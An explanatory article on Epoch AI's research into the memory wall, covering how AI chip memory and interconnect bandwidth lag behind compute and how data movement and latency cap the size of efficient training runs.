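# Epoch AI on the memory wall: how memory and interconnect bandwidth lag behind computing speed

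## What is the memory wall, and how large did Epoch find it to be?

The memory wall is the growing gap between how fast a computer chip can calculate and how fast its memory can supply data. Computer scientists named it in the 1990s, when the concern was ordinary processors. Today it matters most for the chips that train and run AI models. These chips can perform a quadrillion or more operations per second, but they often have to wait for data. Large models also run on many chips at once, so slow links between chips can delay the calculations too.

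In 2023, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, measured the gap between computing speed and bandwidth, and it has published several related analyses since. A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a chip does per second. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second a chip can move between its main memory and its arithmetic units, and interconnect bandwidth is the number it can exchange with other chips.

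### How a chip runs out of data

Large language models mostly multiply matrices. One matrix holds weights, the numbers learned in training. The other holds the inputs for a set of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. No chip has room for all these numbers next to its arithmetic units, so chips have a hierarchy of memories. The registers beside the arithmetic units are the fastest and hold some hundreds of kilobytes. Caches come next, followed by a much slower main memory of tens or hundreds of gigabytes. In most AI chips, the main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, placed beside the processor in the same package.

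To multiply two matrices, the chip reads blocks of both from HBM, passes them through the caches to the registers, multiplies and adds, and writes the result back. Moving the data takes energy as well as time. According to the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), accessing DRAM takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as accessing on-chip memory.

Whether a chip's arithmetic units stay busy depends on the task's arithmetic intensity, which is the ratio of operations to bytes moved. Every chip has a break-even intensity, equal to its peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth, and a task below that value leaves arithmetic units idle. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculate this value for NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. At 8-bit precision, where each number takes up one byte, the H100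 can do about 1e15 multiply-accumulates (MAC) per second. A MAC is one multiplication and one addition, so it counts as two FLOP. The H100's memory moves 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), so its break-even intensity is about 299 MAC per byte.

Now take a matrix with M rows and K columns and multiply it by one with K rows and N columns. This requires M × N × K MAC. If the chip reads each input once and writes each output once, it moves MK + KN + MN bytes. Arithmetic and data movement take equally long when

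1/M + 1/N + 1/K = 1/299.

When an H100 multiplies square matrices with sides of about 896, it spends roughly 0.72 microseconds on the arithmetic and the same on moving data, and it can do both at once. Halving the sides cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the chip can then reach at most half of its peak speed.

The problem is far worse with thin matrices. When a model processes a single token with a 10,000 by 10,000 weight matrix, the H100 needs 0.1 microseconds for the arithmetic and about 30 microseconds to read the weights, so it is idle more than 99% of the time. Tokens processed together can share the weights once the chip has read them, but it would take around 320 tokens for the arithmetic to last as long as the reading.

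In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on an Intel server processor. They compared BERT-Base, which processes all the tokens of a text at once, with GPT-2, which generates one token at a time and rereads its weights for each. The two models have largely the same configuration and need similar amounts of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer at every text length. The test handled one text at a time, the least favorable case for GPT-2, and Gholami and colleagues note that GPT-2 would behave more like BERT with large batches.

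### Why memory is harder to speed up

Arithmetic units fill the area of a chip, but connections to memory have to leave through its edge. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that space along this edge is scarce. HBM has to sit directly against the processor to keep delay and energy use down, and it can occupy only two of the four sides because the other two are used for links to other chips. A single stack of HBM3E, the generation before the current one, needs more than 1,000 wires to the processor. Ordinary circuit boards can't hold wires that densely, so manufacturers mount the processor and its memory on an intermediate layer that can.

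Since there is little room along the edge, manufacturers build upward. Extra layers add capacity but not bandwidth, which comes from adding stacks or making each stack's connection wider or faster. Taller stacks are also harder to make. Even if each layer bonds correctly 99% of the time, about one in nine twelve-layer stacks fails. It is also hard to remove heat from the stack and deliver power to the top. Bandwidth is still improving, though. HBM4, the generation in the newest chips, doubles the width of each stack's connection to 2,048 bits.

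### Where the name comes from

The computer scientist John Ousterhout warned in 1990 that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processors. The term "memory wall" comes from Wulf and McKee's *Hitting the Memory Wall* (1994). According to a 2008 conference talk by Kruger, they assumed that processors were improving by 80% a year and DRAM by 7%. At those rates, the gap widens by about 68% a year.

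Their reasoning was about caches. Suppose a program finds 80% of its data in the cache and fetches the other 20% from DRAM. That is one fetch for every five operations, so if a fetch takes longer than five operations, DRAM limits the program's speed and a faster processor doesn't help. TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy* objects that Wulf and McKee wrongly treat the share of fetches as fixed. The objection seems right, and it also applies to AI chips. In the 896 calculation, for example, multiplying larger matrices reuses each number more often and so needs fewer bytes per operation. A chip's specifications can therefore show how much reuse a program needs to avoid the memory wall, but not whether a given program will achieve it.

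### Epoch's measurement

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues, measured the gap for AI hardware. They compiled the specifications of 47 AI accelerators from 2010 to 2023, mostly chips that researchers had used in notable experiments, and compared them with 1,948 other graphics processors (GPUs) from 2006 to 2021. They fitted an exponential trend to each quantity, then redrew the sample at random 1,000 times and refitted the trend each time to see how much the result depended on which chips were included.

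| Quantity, AI accelerators | Doubling time | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed at 32 bits (FP32) | 2.3 years | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| Memory capacity | 4 years | 3 to 6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.1 years | 3 to 5 |

Computing speed, which doubles every 2.3 years, grows about 20-fold in a decade, while bandwidth, which doubles every 4.1 years, grows about 5.5-fold. The arithmetic a chip could do per byte therefore grew nearly fourfold in a decade, or about 14% a year. This is much slower than Wulf and McKee's 68% a year, though they compared different quantities.

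The intervals for speed and bandwidth don't overlap, so speed seems to have grown faster than bandwidth over this period. The size of the gap is much less certain. After ten years, it would be only 1.4-fold with the slowest growth in speed and the fastest growth in bandwidth that the intervals allow, and almost sevenfold with the opposite extremes. The ordinary GPUs show the same pattern less strongly, since their bandwidth doubled every 3.6 years.

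These are also peak figures from manufacturers' data sheets. Epoch AI notes that AI training typically reaches 20% to 70% of peak arithmetic speed. The trend describes a single chip, while the combined bandwidth of all AI chips sold has grown much faster, about 4.1-fold a year by Epoch AI's count, as companies have bought more and better chips.

Memory capacity also matters, because when a model doesn't fit on one chip, engineers have to spread it over several, which must then exchange intermediate results. Engineers can avoid some of this by discarding results and recomputing them later. Gholami and colleagues cite one such method that cuts memory use by up to a factor of five in exchange for 20% more arithmetic. This trade is attractive because arithmetic has become more plentiful relative to memory.

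### The evidence on interconnect is thinner

Epoch AI also concluded in 2023 that interconnect bandwidth grows more slowly than computing speed, but it did not fit a trend for interconnect. The results table gives growth rates for speed and memory but lists "NA" for interconnect, even though the dataset had bandwidth figures for 45 chips.

For interconnect, Epoch compares two kinds of link. PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection inside a computer, went from 32 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in 2011 to 128 GB/s in 2023, doubling every six years, which is much slower than the growth in arithmetic speed. NVIDIA's own chip-to-chip link, NVLink, reached 900 GB/s on the H100, seven times as fast as PCIe. Whether interconnect lagged therefore depends heavily on which link one follows. Going from PCIe in 2011 to NVLink on the H100 is a 28-fold increase, or a doubling about every two and a half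 years, which is hardly slower than the growth in FP32 speed. Two endpoints from different technologies don't make a trend, but buyers of high-end AI chips did make that switch, and the PCIe figures alone don't reflect it.

Gholami and colleagues do fit a trend for interconnect. They estimate that, over 20 years, peak computing speed grew 3.0-fold every two years, DRAM bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold.

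| | Gholami and colleagues, doubling time | Epoch AI, doubling time | Gholami and colleagues, ten-year growth | Epoch AI, ten-year growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 1.3 years | 2.3 years | 243× | 20× |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 10× | 5.5× |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 4.1 years | no fitted trend | 5.4× | no fitted trend |

The two studies agree on the order but not on the size, and they disagree most about arithmetic. This is probably partly because Gholami and colleagues start with a general-purpose processor from the 1990s. Number formats can also account for much of the difference, perhaps most of it.

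 Put more simply, number formats probably explain most of the rest.

### What 32-bit figures leave out

Epoch AI used FP32 for its main trend because FP32 figures were available for nearly every chip in the sample. But AI developers have largely moved to number formats with fewer bits, and chipmakers have added tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices. On average, 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores ran 8 times as fast as FP32 on the same chip, and on the H100 it ran 15 times as fast. Multiplying the decade's 20-fold growth by 8 gives about 160-fold, much closer to Gholami and colleagues' figure of 243-fold.

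Memory also benefits from the switch to 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each instead of four, so the same bandwidth delivers twice as many. But arithmetic is 8 times as fast, so the gap is still 4 times as wide as the FP32 trend suggests. If developers moved from FP32 to 16-bit tensor cores over a decade, the gap would grow about 15-fold instead of nearly fourfold.

An H100 can stay busy multiplying square matrices with sides of only about 120 when it uses ordinary FP32 arithmetic, but with 16-bit tensor cores the sides must be close to 890. Moving to 8 bits barely changes this break-even size, because it doubles the H100's arithmetic speed and halves the bytes per number.

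When Epoch AI later launched a larger hardware database, it estimated that raw operations per second grew about 20% a year, with further gains from tensor cores and lower precision. Memory bandwidth grew at roughly the same rate in the 2023 study. If the estimate is right, most of the gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth comes from specialized circuits and smaller number formats, and little comes from faster general arithmetic.

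### From the V100 to Rubin

To avoid mixing these effects, the table compares successive generations of NVIDIA's main data-center GPUs at a single precision, 16 bits, on tensor cores. It excludes "sparse" speeds, which apply only when many of the numbers are zero. The V100 and A100 figures are NVIDIA's published specifications for the SXM versions (80 GB for the A100). Rubin's come from NVIDIA's current product page, which lists the system as available.

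Blackwell's memory and NVLink bandwidth figures are derived from a comparison with Rubin by the hardware news site Wccftech. Patel and colleagues also give 8 TB/s for its memory bandwidth. Its 16-bit speed is the least well sourced number here because it rests on a ratio in valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, a user's post on a Korean website.

| GPU | 16-bit TFLOP/s | Memory, TB/s | NVLink, TB/s | FLOP per byte of memory traffic | FLOP per byte of NVLink traffic |
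|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 139 | 417 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 153 | 520 |
| H100 (2022) | 990 | 3.35 | 0.9 | 296 | 1,100 |
| Blackwell (2024) | about 2,500 | 8 | 1.8 | about 310 | about 1,390 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 19.2 | 3.0 | 208 | 1,330 |

At 16 bits, the memory gap has narrowed since 2023. It doubled between the V100 and the H100, barely changed with Blackwell, and fell by about a third with Rubin. On Epoch's original FP32 measure, the gap narrowed even more, because FP32 speed only doubled from the H100 to Rubin while memory bandwidth grew almost sixfold.

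At 8 bits, by contrast, bandwidth has fallen further behind computing speed. Rubin does 17,500 TFLOP/s, nearly nine times the H100's speed, and its ratio is about 910 FLOP per byte against the H100's 590. A square matrix now has to be about 1,370 on a side to keep the chip busy, up from 896. The valley.town post plausibly attributes the change to NVIDIA doubling the width of Rubin's tensor cores only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA's figures fit that explanation, since halving the precision from 16 to 8 bits doubles the H100's speed but more than quadruples Rubin's. Developers who train at 16 bits therefore have more bandwidth per operation than in 2023, while those who have moved to 8 bits have less.

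A few months earlier, NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin listed 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per GPU, according to a table published by Wccftech. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported on October 31 that NVIDIA had changed the specifications. The current page lists 19.2 and 3.0 TB/s, with the same tensor-core speeds as before. In this case only bandwidth fell short of the original specifications, though one product is not much evidence.

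Interconnect bandwidth has still grown more slowly than computing speed at both precisions. NVLink bandwidth per GPU has grown 3.3-fold since the H100, while 16-bit arithmetic speed has grown fourfold and 8-bit almost ninefold. NVLink connected eight H100s at full speed inside one server, and it now connects 72 Rubin GPUs in a rack. But a training run on tens of thousands of GPUs has to send some of its traffic between racks, where each Rubin GPU has 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth, less than a sixth of its NVLink bandwidth.

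## How large can a training run grow before data movement leaves chips idle?

Companies have scaled up training mostly by adding chips, so more traffic has to cross these slower links. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* (2024), the original Transformer of 2017 took 8 GPUs and 12 hours to train, while Llama 3.1 405B took around 16,000 GPUs and about two months. When engineers divide the same work among more chips, each chip does less arithmetic but the chips exchange more data, so eventually they spend much of their time waiting for data.

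Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a training run can grow before data movement leaves chips idle. They used a formula and a simulation because an experiment would have taken millions of GPUs. Their best guess for a three-month run on H100s is 2e28 FLOP, 40 times the compute of the largest training run Epoch AI knows of.

### Four ways to split the work

Training repeats a cycle in which the chips run a batch of tokens forward through the model's layers, work backward through the layers to compute how each weight should change (the gradient), and then update the weights. Each token requires about 6 FLOP per weight, 2 on the way forward and 4 on the way back. Engineers can divide this work among chips in four ways.

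In **data parallelism**, several copies of the model each process their own share of the batch. The copies work independently until the end of the backward pass, when they add up their gradients so that they all make the same update. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce. Each copy has to receive about two numbers for every number in the sum, however many copies there are.

**Tensor parallelism** splits each weight matrix across chips. Each chip has only part of every result, so the chips have to combine their parts after every one or two multiplications. No other method needs such frequent communication, and engineers usually keep it within a group of chips connected by NVLink.

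With **pipeline parallelism**, each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next chip. This moves little data, but the last chip is idle until the first results reach it. Engineers so cut the batch into microbatches and send them through one after another. With p stages and m microbatches, a simple pipeline is idle for a fraction (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. An eight-stage pipeline would be idle 88% of the time if the whole batch went through at once, and 18% with 32 microbatches. A newer schedule by Qi and colleagues (2024) removes the idle time, given at least 2p − 1 microbatches. But splitting a batch into more microbatches leaves fewer tokens in each, and the chips must reread their weights for every microbatch.

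**Expert parallelism** works only for mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models. Their layers contain several sets of weights, called experts, and each token uses only one or a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips at every layer.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that there are no other methods. A single matrix multiplication can only be split by tokens or by weights, and any further splitting requires assigning different multiplications to different chips.

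| Method | What it divides | When chips communicate | Numbers moved per update, whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | the batch | once per update | 2N(k − 1) |
| Tensor | the weight matrices | after every one or two multiplications | about 8bL√(wfk), for large k |
| Pipeline | the sequence of layers | between stages | 2bw(k − 1) |
| Expert | the experts in each layer | at every layer | 2bw(L − 1)(k − 1)/k |

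Here k is the number of ways a method splits the work, N the number of parameters (weights), b the batch size in tokens and L the number of layers. The model represents each token as a list of w numbers, which expands to f numbers inside each layer.

Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, was trained by combining 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. With its batch of about 4 million tokens, the formulas give roughly 0.7 trillion numbers moved per update for pipeline parallelism, 23 trillion for data parallelism and more than 100 trillion for tensor parallelism. Data parallelism alone across 4,096 GPUs would have moved about 1,500 trillion, and each GPU would have needed enough memory to hold the whole model.

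Combining methods of parallelism reduces data movement because the traffic from each method adds, while the numbers of ways they split the work multiply. Falcon's 64, 8 and 8 multiply to 4,096 but add up to only 80. For very large clusters, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that traffic is lowest when tensor parallelism grows with the square root of the number of chips, and data and pipeline parallelism each grow with the fourth root. A cluster 16 times as large would then use four times as much tensor parallelism and twice as much data and pipeline parallelism.

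### Why the pieces get too small

The problem comes from how training compute grows with model size. Under the Chinchilla scaling law (Hoffmann et al., 2022), developers get the most from their compute when they train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with N parameters then takes about 120N² FLOP to train. But each update takes 6Nb FLOP, where b is the batch size in tokens, so the work per update grows only in proportion to N if the batch size stays the same.

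Suppose a developer makes a model ten times as large and wants to train it in the same three months:

1. Training takes 100 times as much compute, so the developer needs 100 times as many chips.
2. The model sees ten times as many tokens, so it needs ten times as many updates, each in a tenth of the time.
3. Each update involves ten times as much arithmetic, but 100 times as many chips share it. Every chip gets a tenth of the work it had before.

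As each chip's matrices shrink, their arithmetic intensity falls, until moving the data takes longer than multiplying it. Larger batches reduce this problem, but they stop helping much beyond a certain size. Falcon-180B's training run was still far from being limited by data movement. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each of its GPUs multiplied a 12,288 by 6,144 matrix with a batch of 2,048 tokens, which takes an A100 about a millisecond and is enough work to keep the chip busy.

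### A formula for the limit

How small can the pieces get? The links between servers are the tightest constraint, so the formula treats each eight-GPU server as one large chip. Say a server holds a d by d piece of a weight matrix and processes n tokens at a time. Its arithmetic grows with d²n, but the results it exchanges with other servers grow only with dn, so a wide piece keeps network traffic low relative to arithmetic. The two take equally long when

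d = 4C / 3B_net,

where C is the server's speed in MAC per second and B_net is how many numbers per second it can receive from other servers.

Memory sets the minimum for n. For every group of n tokens, the server has to read and rewrite its running total of gradients, which is as large as its piece of the weights. To keep up, it needs

n = C / B_mem,

where B_mem is how many numbers per second memory can move in one direction. For a server with eight H100s, these minimums are about 26,400 for d and 591 for n.

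The minimums cap the number of servers that can share a dense model (one without experts) at bwf / 2d²n. Extra layers don't raise this cap. They allow more pipeline stages, but the longer pipeline needs more microbatches, which uses up the gain. Combining the cap with the Chinchilla law gives the largest run that keeps its chips busy:

T = (1 / 960E) × (b/L × Ct / d²n)².

- T is the training compute in MAC (double it for FLOP).
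- E is the number of experts per layer, or 1 for a dense model.
- b is the batch size in tokens, and L is the number of layers.
- C is the speed of one server, and t is the length of the run in seconds.
- d and n are the minimums above.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a batch of 4 million tokens and 100 layers, so b/L is 40,000. In three months, a server with eight H100s can do about 3.1e22 multiply-accumulates (MAC), and d²n is about 4.1e11. The result is a training run of 9.6e27 MAC, or about 2e28 FLOP. The model would have about 13 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 2.5 million H100s running at full 16-bit speed.

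The expression inside the large brackets is squared. Doubling the batch size lets developers train a model with twice as many parameters, which takes four times the compute, and halving the number of layers has the same effect. If batch size and depth grow at the same rate, their effects cancel out. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect roughly this, though they call their evidence weak.

The length of the run matters just as much, since extending a run from three months to six would quadruple the limit. Three months is only a convention, though Epoch AI notes that runs rarely exceed six months because the hardware and software could become obsolete. Developers have already lengthened their runs, which Epoch AI estimates accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

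### Why the H100's limit is lower than the A100's

The same formula gives 3e28 FLOP for the A100, the H100's slower predecessor, because d and n both rise with arithmetic speed. Substituting d and n into the formula shows that the limit grows with the fourth power of network bandwidth and the square of memory bandwidth but falls with the fourth power of arithmetic speed.

An H100 server has twice the network bandwidth of an A100 server, about 2.2 times the memory bandwidth and about 3.2 times the arithmetic speed. The better bandwidth raises the limit on training run size about 75-fold, but the faster arithmetic lowers it about 100-fold, so the H100's limit is three quarters of the A100's.

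An H100 cluster would still finish any given run sooner than an equally large A100 cluster. The limit marks only where a chip starts to fall short of its own peak speed, and the H100's peak is higher.

### What the simulation found

The formula considers one bottleneck at a time, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation that combines them. It includes the chip's caches as well as its main memory, separate speeds for links within and between servers, and the delays of individual operations. They also measured how much GPUs slow down when hot and adjusted the speeds accordingly. For each training run, the simulation tries every combination of the four methods and searches for the smallest cluster that can finish in three months.

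They define the limit as the point where utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

| GPU | Formula, dense models | Simulation, dense models | Simulation, sparse models |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1e27 | 3e27 | 2e27 |
| A100 | 3e28 | 3e28 | 2e29 |
| H100 | 2e28 | 2e28 | 7e28 |

The simulation agrees well with the formula, but this is a limited check because both make similar assumptions about batch size, depth and training data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph summarize the results as about 1e27 to 1e29 FLOP. Much of that range reflects differences between the chips, so it isn't an error bar for the H100. They expect the formula to be accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

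The results for sparse models are even less certain. In the formula, sparsity lowers the limit unless it also allows larger batches. The simulation assumes that batch size can grow with the square root of the number of experts, which is just enough to cancel that reduction in the formula, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had little evidence for this assumption.

### What the calculation leaves out

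Most of the simplifications make the limit too high:

- **Failures.** The simulated GPUs never break down. In a cluster of a million or more, some would fail all the time, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think developers could probably manage this.
- **Uneven experts.** Every expert gets the same number of tokens. In practice some are more popular, and the other chips would have to wait for them. Each token also goes to only one expert, which avoids the extra traffic of combining several experts' results.
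- **Attention.** The calculation ignores most of the cost of attention, the step that relates tokens to one another. The arithmetic is fairly small when texts are much shorter than f, which was about 49,000 for Falcon-180B. But attention can also add a lot of memory traffic when a chip handles fewer tokens at a time than a text contains, as it might near the limit.
- **Overlap.** Chips can do most of their communication while they calculate. Only the exchange of gradients and the filling and emptying of the pipeline take extra time.

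Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore think their results are probably an upper bound. That seems a little too confident, because they also mention a technique that would raise the limit. Some network equipment can add up numbers as they travel between chips, which roughly halves the data each GPU receives in an all-reduce. Since the limit scales with the fourth power of network bandwidth, this could raise it as much as 16-fold if it worked for all traffic between servers.

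The formula uses 16-bit numbers. Switching to 8 bits would double both the H100's arithmetic speed and the quantity of numbers its links can carry per second, so the limit would rise fourfold. The limit would rise this much only if developers also used 8 bits for the gradients and results that the chips exchange.

### Past the limit, runs become wasteful

Developers can still train beyond 2e28 FLOP if they accept more idle chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that when bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilization typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. In the fourth-root case, a cluster 16 times as large runs at half the utilization, so it does eight times as much computation in the same time. Adding chips keeps helping until about 2e31 FLOP, where delays prevent any further gain.

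Cost may limit training runs before data movement does. At the September 2024 rental price of about $3.50 per H100-hour, 2e28 FLOP would cost about $20 billion even if the chips ran at full 16-bit speed, and 1e30 FLOP would cost about $1 trillion.

### How close are today's training runs?

In November 2024, Epoch AI expected training runs to reach 2e28 FLOP in around three years. It assumed growth of 4 to 5 times a year from the largest known model, which used 5e25 FLOP. At that rate, reaching 2e28 FLOP would take about four years, until some time between mid-2028 and early 2029. Three years is about right for the rounder figures in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's abstract, where the limit is about 1e28 FLOP and two orders of magnitude away.

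In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. Developers now disclose little about their models, so larger runs may well exist. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) estimates about 1.3e27 FLOP for the pre-training of the largest 2026 models, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

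| Starting point | Training compute, FLOP | Growth needed to reach 2e28 | Years at 5× a year | Years at 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known model in late 2024 | 5e25 | 400× | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5e26 | 40× | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Nesov's estimate for 2026 | 1.3e27 | 15× | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Counting from Grok 4's release, a training run would reach 2e28 FLOP in late 2027 at that rate, as Epoch originally forecast. But the same rate implies a run of nearly 5e27 FLOP by now, and none is publicly known. Nesov expects 2e28 FLOP in 2028, which seems more plausible. His 2028 model would be sparse and use newer chips than the H100, so the 7e28 FLOP limit for sparse models is the better comparison, although the chips would still differ.

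Existing chips could support training runs closer to the limit than any known run. The largest data center Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At full 16-bit speed, it would perform about 1.2e28 FLOP in three months, though real training runs achieve much less than full speed. Companies also need their chips for other work. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. He says it would have been "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to use about half its GPUs for three months on such a run, because it needed them to serve users and run experiments.

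Developers have also moved compute from pre-training to post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers and learns from how well they score. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes GPT-5's smaller final training run to this shift.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculation doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where many copies of a model can generate answers without exchanging gradients and need new weights only from time to time. Generating answers can therefore be spread over more chips without running into the same network limit, though reading weights from memory can still slow it down. If a large share of Grok 4's compute went into generating answers, Grok 4 was further from the limit than the factor of 40 suggests.

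## What is the latency wall, and what could push the limits back?

Developers who accept idle chips can train models with well over 2e28 FLOP, but there is still a limit. Some training steps must run one after another, and each takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work. When these steps fill the whole training run, adding chips no longer helps. Epoch AI calls this point the latency wall, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put it at about 2e31 FLOP for a three-month run.

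Latency is the delay before an operation or message completes, however little data it involves. A developer can double a cluster's total bandwidth by buying twice as many chips and links, but each message still takes just as long to arrive. Over InfiniBand, a common network for connecting servers, even a tiny message takes about a microsecond. Extra chips still make training somewhat faster when bandwidth is the bottleneck, but when latency is the bottleneck, doubling the number of chips halves their utilization without speeding up training.

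These delays hardly matter today. Falcon-180B's matrix multiplications took about a millisecond each, roughly a hundred times as long as the delays. But a larger model needs more updates in the same three months, which leaves less time for each.

### How to calculate the wall

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so with a batch of B tokens it needs 20N/B updates. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, each layer multiplies two matrices in sequence on the way forward and two on the way back. An update of a model with L layers therefore takes at least 4L multiplications, one after another. If each takes at least τ seconds, the whole run takes at least

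(20N/B) × 4Lτ = 80NLτ/B.

This can't be longer than the time available, t, so

N ≤ tB / 80Lτ.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume three months, a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds:

1. Each update takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months leaves time for about 2.2 billion updates.
3. At 4 million tokens per update, the model sees about 9 quadrillion tokens, which is enough for 4.4e14 (440 trillion) parameters.
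4. Training such a model takes 120N², or about 2e31 FLOP.

This would cost about $20 trillion at the 2024 rental price even if the chips ran at full speed, and near the latency wall they would be idle most of the time.

The 9-microsecond figure is based partly on measurement. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed smaller and smaller multiplications on an A100, and none finished in less than about 4.5 microseconds, because the GPU needs time to start and finish each job. They chose 9 microseconds to allow for network delays as well.

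Since training compute grows with the square of N, cutting the delay tenfold would raise the wall a hundredfold, to about 2e33 FLOP. The wall is just as sensitive to errors in the estimated delay. In a standard tree-shaped network, delay grows with the number of chips, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it doesn't. An earlier Epoch AI estimate for 16 servers in such a network is 50 microseconds per multiplication. With that delay and the other assumptions unchanged, the wall would be at about 7e29 FLOP.

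Latency also starts to leave chips idle before the wall. A pipeline schedule that keeps every chip busy takes longer to process a batch than one designed purely for speed, so even with unlimited bandwidth, utilization would start to fall at about 3e30 FLOP, a ninth of the compute at the wall.

### How the wall fits with Epoch's forecast for 2030

The 50-microsecond estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, three months before the data movement paper. It treats latency as one of four constraints on training runs:

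| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would limit their size first, followed by chip production.

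The later estimate of 2e31 FLOP falls within the August range for latency, but this is partly a coincidence, because the differences in their assumptions nearly cancel out. In August, Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the rumored figure for GPT-4, and runs of up to nine months, both of which raise the wall. It also assumed longer delays and much deeper models (one example implies about 850 layers), which lower it.

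The August forecast that 2e29 FLOP is feasible didn't count bandwidth inside a data center as a constraint, but it is compatible with chips starting to sit idle at 2e28 FLOP. The 2e28 limit grows with the square of the run's length, so training for nine months instead of three would allow about 1.8e29 FLOP efficiently. Developers could also finish a 2e29 FLOP run in three months by accepting lower utilization. Utilization falls so quickly in larger clusters that they would need roughly 20 to 30 times as many H100s for ten times the computation.

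### Faster links and larger NVLink groups

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated H100 clusters with better hardware. The table shows how far each improvement would move the limit on efficient runs.

| Hardware | Dense models, FLOP | Sparse models, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard H100 cluster | 2e28 | 7e28 |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1e29 | 7e28 |
| NVLink speed across the whole cluster | 4e29 | 7e29 |
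| NVLink speed everywhere, delays cut tenfold | 5e31 | 1e32 |
| Unlimited network bandwidth, delays cut tenfold | 9e31 | 6e32 |

For dense models, shorter delays alone raise the limit fivefold and faster links alone raise it 20-fold, but together they raise it 2,500-fold. With only one of these improvements, the chips soon run into the other bottleneck. The combined limit is higher than 2e31 FLOP because shorter delays also raise the latency wall.

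A tenfold cut in latency looks hard. It would leave 900 nanoseconds to do a multiplication and exchange the results. Light takes about that long to travel through 180 meters of optical fiber, so chips that share a layer would have to sit close together. According to Epoch AI, latency has also improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

The bandwidth limit is more likely to rise, because NVLink groups have grown from eight GPUs to 72. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the limit grows with the square of the group's size if bandwidth per GPU stays the same. H100s in groups of 72 would therefore raise the limit 81-fold, to almost 2e30 FLOP.

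That is too optimistic, because the formula ignores delays and the traffic within each group. The simulation includes both, and it reaches only 4e29 FLOP even with NVLink speed across the whole cluster. Rubin's ratios of 16-bit arithmetic to memory and NVLink bandwidth are fairly close to the H100's, so the same reasoning should roughly apply to it. The 2e28 limit is therefore probably too low for 2026 hardware, perhaps by a factor of ten.

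Optical links can extend these groups beyond a rack. Google uses optical switches to connect up to 9,216 of its Ironwood chips, released in 2025. But messages between distant chips pass through other chips, so large groups help more with bandwidth than with latency. Direct connections between all servers would keep delays from growing with the size of the cluster, though Epoch AI notes that they would make the network more complex.

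### Why batch size matters so much

Larger batches raise both the latency wall and the efficient limit, because they reduce the number of updates. In the formulas, doubling the batch size quadruples both limits.

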